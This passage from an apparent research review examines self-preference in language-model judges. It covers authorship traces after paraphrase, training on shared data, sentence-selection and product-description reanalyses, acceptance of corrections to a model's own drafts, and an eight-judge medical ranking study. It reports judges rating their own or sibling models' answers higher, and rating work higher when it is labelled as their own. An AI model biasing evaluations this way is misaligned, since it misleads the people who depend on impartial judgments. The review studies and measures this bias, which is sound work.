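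*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to rewrite answers from eight models of different families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1. Accuracy in identifying which model wrote an answer was 81.4% on the originals and 71.9% after a full paraphrase. When the researchers also cut the beginning and end of each paraphrase and removed the formatting, punctuation and capital letters, accuracy fell to 55.9%, still far above the 12.5% expected from random guessing. This agrees with the result for summaries and makes it unlikely that layout alone explains the accuracy.

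Traces of authorship are weaker in short texts and in tasks that leave little freedom. After the heaviest treatment, accuracy was only 22% to 27% on 50 words from an answer, compared with about 50% on the whole answer. On unedited answers, a classifier trained on other sets of prompts identified the right model 95.3% of the time for arguments and advice, but only 35.9% of the time for rewriting a given passage. Many AlpacaEval requests leave a model free to choose its content, so these traces are more likely to survive a rewrite there than in the short reasons about a story that Mahbub and Feng used.

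### Whether a judge can use these traces

A classifier that finds a trace shows only that the text contains it. Sun and colleagues trained their classifiers on thousands of labelled answers, while a judge is given two unlabelled answers and must pick the better one. With ten training examples, a classifier telling the four small chat models apart reached only 40.3% accuracy.

A judge is more like a classifier trained only on originals. Its training data may include much of its own model family's writing, but probably very little of that writing rewritten humorously by DeepSeek-V3. The low figures from Tripto and colleagues and from Armstrong's first test are therefore a better guide to what it might recognise. They are consistent with some recognition, but much less than 91%.

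A judge's knowledge of its family's style may also be out of date. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) retested the method of Sun and colleagues on unparaphrased text from five model families, training it on text from one older version of each. The method identified the right family for 99.6% of new texts by those same versions, but for only 72.0% of texts by later versions, and for 65.3% when the kind of writing changed as well.

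In the rewriting experiment, each judge also compared its own answers with those of a model from the same family, which are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues could distinguish unedited answers by Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B 83.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, Modarres and colleagues report 62.1% before a paraphrase and 55.8% after it. The versions without instruction training may differ more, since the 8B model's answers are probably much worse. But if they are as alike as the trained versions, Llama-3.1-8B had little left to identify its own answers by, and recognition poorly explains its remaining 7.2 points.

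Traces could also affect a verdict even if the judge doesn't recognise its own answer. Ko and colleagues' second method trains a separate adaptation of one language model for each family and attributes a text to the family whose adaptation predicts it best. It correctly attributed 84.3% of the texts by later versions, clearly more than the ordinary classifier did, so a text's predictability is a good clue to its author. If a rewritten answer still has such a trace, it may also still be more predictable to the judge that wrote the original, and the familiarity account would then predict that some preference remains.

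Chen, Wang and colleagues did not measure perplexity or self-recognition on the rewritten answers, so it is unclear whether familiarity or recognition contributes to the remaining preference.

### Training two models to write alike

Training two models on the same examples is another way to give their answers the same style. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on UltraChat, a large set of conversations written by ChatGPT. When the two models then judged each other's answers, their DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points. The standard instruction-trained versions, which Meta and Alibaba had trained on different data, scored 6.1 and 7.6.

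Training two models on the same data can make their answers much harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues trained both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on UltraChat, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on Llama's answers and one on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. A model's recognisable style thus comes largely from its training examples, so a judge that favours this style should also favour other models with similar training.

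Self-preference and traces of authorship both shrink when two models share their training data, as the recognition hypothesis predicts. But both models also learn from the shared examples what to include in an answer and perhaps what to value in one. The familiarity account predicts the same result, because each model should find the other's answers more predictable. An explanation based on content predicts it too, because the answers should make more similar points.

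## Tests that leave the text alone and vary the judge or the named author

A rewrite can damage an answer or leave traces of its author, so researchers have to show that it did neither. Another approach is to leave each text unchanged and vary the judge or the author named in the prompt. If a model still rates its own text higher than other judges do, damage from rewriting cannot be the reason.

Researchers have used four designs of this kind. Three showed little or no self-preference among unlabelled texts, and the fourth showed it in all eight judges tested.

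### Choosing sentences instead of writing them

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, by Chae, Kim and colleagues, removed personal style by having models select sentences instead of writing them. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose from a fixed set of 200 sentences, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked 20 sentences as the most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. All ten models then rated the 300 unlabelled selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

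The selections still differed from model to model. A simple classifier that compares each selection with the most similar ones identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It correctly identified all 30 selections by GPT-5.5 but only 3 of the 30 by Mistral Large 3, so some judges had a much clearer pattern of their own to respond to than others.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to the scores:

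score = baseline + β × (1 if the judge made the selection, otherwise 0) + judge + selector + selection

β is the number of extra points a judge gives to its own selections, after the last three terms allow for strict judges, models that choose well, and individual selections that score unusually high or low. It was +0.181 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.23) with all ten judges and +0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06) without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Chae and colleagues excluded these two because they barely varied their scores, putting at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring values for every quality.

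Removing Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 makes the effect disappear, even though neither judge visibly favoured itself. Llama rated its own selections 0.04 points above the others, and Mistral rated its own 0.08 below. Every model appears once as a judge and once as a selector, so differences in quality cancel out over all ten, and 0.181 is the average of the ten raw gaps. For β to fall to 0.003 without these two, the other eight judges must have rated the selections by Llama and Mistral about one point lower than the rest. Llama and Mistral gave those weak selections about the same marks as everyone else's, and the formula counts this as favouring themselves. A judge that guesses gets a high DBG score for the same reason. Excluding the two is therefore reasonable if the aim is to measure favouritism and not the failure to notice a weak selection.

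Chae and colleagues also refitted the model on all ten judges, allowing each judge its own degree of self-preference. The average stayed at +0.181, but its interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44 because the judges differed so much. This result is compatible with no self-preference and with a self-preference of almost half a point on a seven-point scale. The average could also combine judges that favour themselves with judges that do the opposite, a mix that Yang and colleagues found for answers of equal quality.

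The paper treats the result as evidence against the familiarity account, on the grounds that a judge should find its own pattern of choices the most familiar. But that account is about predictable wording, and all the selections came from the same 200 sentences. If familiar wording causes self-preference, self-preference should disappear in this experiment, and it largely did.

The experiment is also a limited test of whether judges favour their own opinions, because the models chose sentences for their usefulness in a story and then rated them on other criteria. Kimi K2.6 scored the sentences it had chosen 2.28 points higher than the others for coherence but 1.04 points lower for originality.

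### A taste for one's own text or for any model's text

A judge that prefers its own answer to a human's may favour all model-written text equally. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected data that can separate this general preference from a preference for the judge's own text. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) wrote descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films that already had human-written descriptions. Each model then chose between the human's description and a model's for every model's descriptions, including its own, with each pair shown in both orders.

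The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 89% of the time on average, while human research assistants did so 36% of the time. The gap was smaller for papers (78% against 61%) and films (70% against 58%). Only 13 assistants took part, so the human figures are rough.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, by Dmitrij Żatuchin, reanalysed these choices to find out whether models preferred their own descriptions in particular. The results for each kind of item form a grid of 25 cells, with one cell for every combination of a writer (the generator) and a chooser (the selector). Żatuchin modelled the share of choices that went to the model's text in each cell as

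share = average + writer effect + chooser effect + γ × (1 if writer and chooser are the same model, otherwise 0)

The writer effect measures how often choosers overall pick a given model's descriptions, and the chooser effect measures how often a given chooser picks model-written descriptions in general. The own-model premium, γ, is how much more often a chooser picks its own text than these two effects predict. Because the grid is complete, γ equals the average of the five cells in which a model judges its own descriptions minus the average of the other twenty. For products, these averages are 78.8% and 77.5%, so the premium is 1.3 percentage points.

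| Descriptions | Own-model premium (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Products | +1.3 | −2.6 to 5.3 |
| Paper abstracts | −1.0 | −4.6 to 2.7 |
| Film summaries | +5.4 | −1.3 to 12.1 |
| All three | +1.9 | −0.8 to 4.6 |

Żatuchin tested whether the pooled premium of 1.9 percentage points could be due to chance by changing which chooser counted as each writer's own model, in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these arrangements gave a premium at least as large. The pooled data had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points and an 80% chance of detecting one of 3.4 points, so the test could have missed a premium of two or three points. A premium of that size would be much smaller than the models' general preference for GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones.

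Position bias makes this limit less strict than it looks. In the runs that recorded positions, the order of the descriptions typically decided about 40% of items. Because both orders count, these items pull every share towards 50%, so a premium of 7 points on the other 60% would appear as about 4 points overall. Position can also badly distort a single result. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 63% of the time, but 83% once Żatuchin removed the items decided by order.

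Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. If models have the same preferences, a text that suits one should suit the others. The counts are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The age of the models is a bigger limitation, since none is newer than 2024.

The same calculation gives a larger premium for an experiment by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*. They gave four models questions, each with two passages, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by a model. In the cases that Żatuchin used, only the Wikipedia passage led to the right answer. The models still tended to follow the model-written passage, and for three of the four models that wrote passages, the model that followed them most often was the one that had written them.

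Żatuchin calculates an own-model premium of +0.148 for this experiment. This is not directly comparable with the +0.019 for descriptions, because Tan and colleagues used a scale from −1 (always follows Wikipedia) to +1 (always follows the model's passage), which is twice as long as a scale of shares. Converted to shares, the premium is about 7 percentage points, still well above the 1.9 points for descriptions.

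Żatuchin offers two reasons for the difference. First, models also favoured passages by related models (the two GPT models, and the two Llama 2 models), so part of the preference is for the model family. Second, a model's own passage contains opinions that the model already tends to produce, whereas a product description contains no opinions to agree or disagree with.

Tan and colleagues had partly tested the second explanation. They asked the models each question without any passage and kept only the cases where the model's answer matched neither passage. For the two models with detailed results, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, the premium calculated in the same way is 0.115 in these cases and 0.13 in the full set. Prior agreement with the answer therefore explains little of the premium for this pair. However, each combination of reader and writer had a different set of questions, which could account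 for some of the remaining premium.

### Corrections to a model's own draft

A model that favours its own writing might also resist corrections to it. Guey and Bougault tested this with IFEval, a set of prompts whose instructions a program can check. They collected drafts that broke an instruction, for example by leaving out a required keyword, and made one small edit to each draft that the program confirmed as a valid fix. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, where the draft appeared as its own earlier reply. A model from another family saw the same draft and edit in a new conversation, with no sign of who had written them.

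The four models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. Over 85 drafts, the model that wrote the draft rejected 15.3% of the valid edits, and models that had not written it rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7) is, if anything, evidence against self-preference. Guey and Bougault say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

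Using a different model as the outsider weakens the comparison, because the result also depends on how strict that model is. All four authors rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of edits to their own drafts. The outsiders rejected 8.8% of edits to GPT-4o mini's drafts but 43.6% of edits to Llama's, so Llama's apparent openness to correction mostly reflects strict outsiders. A fresh copy of the author would have been a better outsider, since it would differ only in not having written the draft.

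The choice also left little room for self-preference, because an edited draft is still almost entirely the author's own text. Accepting the edit does not mean preferring anyone else's style or opinion. When authors rejected an edit, 38 of their 39 stated reasons pointed to a flaw, for example that adding a required name spoiled the rhyme of a limerick. However, a model's stated reason, even if sincere, is not always what determined its choice.

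Results differ on other tasks. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rate the same work more favourably when it appears in their own earlier turn than when it appears in a fresh context. They also found that simply stating who wrote the work has little effect.

### Eight judges ranking the same medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, found self-preference in every judge. Eight models from 2026, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered 620 clinical questions that American doctors had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to every question from best to worst. The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares the ranks that different judges give to the same answer:

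bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

Rank 1 is first place, so the bias is positive when a model ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do. If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2. The average bias was +1.22 positions (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The two columns of average ranks in the table are derived from the study's published averages and win rates.

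| Judge | Average rank from other judges | Average rank from itself | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

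The judges cannot be ranked fairly by the size of their bias. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer first almost every time, but the other judges ranked that answer second on average, so its bias could hardly have been larger. A judge that ranks at random gives its own answers an average rank of 4.5. If the other judges rank those answers seventh on average, it shows a bias of +2.5 without favouring anyone. Poor judgment could therefore explain the small biases of the two Qwen models, but not the bias of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other judges placed Sol's answers near the middle, so ranking at random would give it a bias close to zero.

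The study also used 200 simulated consultations, in which each model played a doctor talking to a patient. The average bias in these was about half as large, ranging from +0.53 to +0.62 positions depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

Comparing judges on the same answer removes any difference in quality that all of them would recognise, but the judges may still differ in their standards, such as how much they value length. The study shows how far each judge departs from the others, but not which one is right, because the physicians' review of the answers is incomplete.

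*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, uses human labels, but its figure also measures how far a judge departs from other judges, not from humans. It takes a judge's preference for a related model's answers, subtracts the preference in human labels, and then subtracts the same difference for six control judges. The human preference appears in both differences, so it cancels out. The result was positive for most pairs of judge and related model.

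The medical judges seem to have favoured their sibling models' answers almost as much as their own. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions better than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues say they cannot separate a judge's preference for its own answer from its preference for its sibling's, because this figure includes both. But we can estimate each preference by also using the average bias of 1.22, which counts the sibling among the seven other judges. If both figures weight all judges equally, a judge ranked its own answer about 1.4 positions better than judges from other families did, and its sibling's about 1.2 positions better.

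So most of the bias probably does not depend on the judge having written that exact answer. It could come from a style or medical standards that the model family shares. The judge might also recognise its family's writing, since Desai and colleagues found that some current models can identify which company's model wrote a text, but not which version.

### Naming the author

After their unlabelled test, Chae and colleagues ran one that varied what the judge was told about authorship. For each judge, they formed 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored nearly the same. They then presented each selection on its own, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false. The table shows the average scores.

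| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Judges scored answers 0.43 points higher on average when the answers were labelled as their own than when they were labelled as another's, and the true author made almost no difference. All ten judges showed this preference. Compared with unlabelled answers, six judges both raised the scores of answers labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another's. For Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only the increase was clear, and for GPT-5.5, only the decrease. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores with either label than with none.

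The near-zero effect of the true author is unsurprising, because the selections were matched so that each judge had already scored both in a pair alike. The main finding is the effect of the label. A model's reputation cannot explain that effect, because this experiment named no model, unlike the 2024 experiment with swapped model names.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals that the same ten models had written and Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten in a common style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. A general bonus alone would have raised feasibility too, so the label may also lead a judge to expect a certain kind of proposal, perhaps one that is bold but hard to carry out.

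In the medical study, hiding the models' names did not protect against self-preference, which fell slightly when the names were revealed. On the same 200 questions, the average bias was 1.24 positions without names and 1.15 with them, a change of −0.094 (95% interval −0.148 to −0.040).

The results may differ because a judge can use a name to recognise its own answer only if it can identify itself by that name. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had models pair the names of AI systems with pleasant and unpleasant words. GPT-4o showed no preference between GPT and Gemini when used through the developer interface, where it was not told which model it was. After a one-line instruction identifying it as ChatGPT, 94% of its pairings favoured GPT, and after one identifying it as Gemini, almost all favoured Gemini. Pairing words is very different from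 grading answers, but these results show that the identity a model is given can affect its preferences more than its true identity does.

This can only be part of the answer, because most of the models that Bai and colleagues tested could at least identify their own family. The label also had more room to matter in Chae and colleagues' task, where judges scored one selection at a time and had little to go on except the sentences and the label. The medical judges compared eight full answers side by side, and several already placed their own near the top.

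### Why the medical judges stand out

Despite their different names, the average Answer Rank Bias, the own-model premium and the coefficient β all compare cases in which the judge and the author are the same model with cases in which they are not. The difference is about 17% of the largest possible difference for the medical rankings, 2% for the descriptions, and between 0% and 3% for the story selections.

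Part of this gap comes from ranking the answers instead of scoring them. The medical judges also scored every answer from 0 to 5, and gave their own answers only 0.17 points more than other judges did, averaged over the eight models. That is 3% of the scale, similar to the story selections with all ten judges included. Because the medical scores were close together, a small advantage in points could move an answer up several places. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but still ranked them above 94% of competing answers, because it was strict with every answer but less strict with its own.

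It also matters what a model's text is compared with. In the data from Laurito and colleagues, a model's description was always paired with a human's, and all five models tended to prefer the model's. A model's preference for its own text over another model's could therefore appear only indirectly, if it chose its own descriptions over human ones slightly more often than it chose the other model's. The medical judges compared model answers directly with each other.

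The tasks also differ in how much a judge can agree or disagree with. Writing a medical answer involves recommending a treatment, deciding which risks to mention and relying on certain evidence. A model that would give the same advice may rank the answer highly because it agrees, which is the shared-belief explanation Mahbub and Feng proposed. Two descriptions of the same product, or a small edit that adds a missing keyword, contain nothing comparable. The story selections reflect a model's choices but make no claims that could be true or false. This pattern fits shared belief, but it also fits a preference for familiar style, because the medical answers kept their original wording.

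Differences between the models explain less. Guey and Bougault used mid-tier models, and the descriptions came from models of 2024 or earlier, so those two results may not hold for current systems. But Chae and colleagues tested models almost as recent as the medical judges and still found little self-preference without labels. The two GPT-5.6 judges do raise the medical average, from about 0.8 positions to 1.22.

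Researchers could separate these explanations by having the medical judges rank eight descriptions of the same product, all written from one list of facts. If the bias stayed as large, it would not require medical content. They could also repeat the ranking on clinical questions where all eight models recommend the same treatment, so that agreement with the recommendation would no longer favour any one answer.
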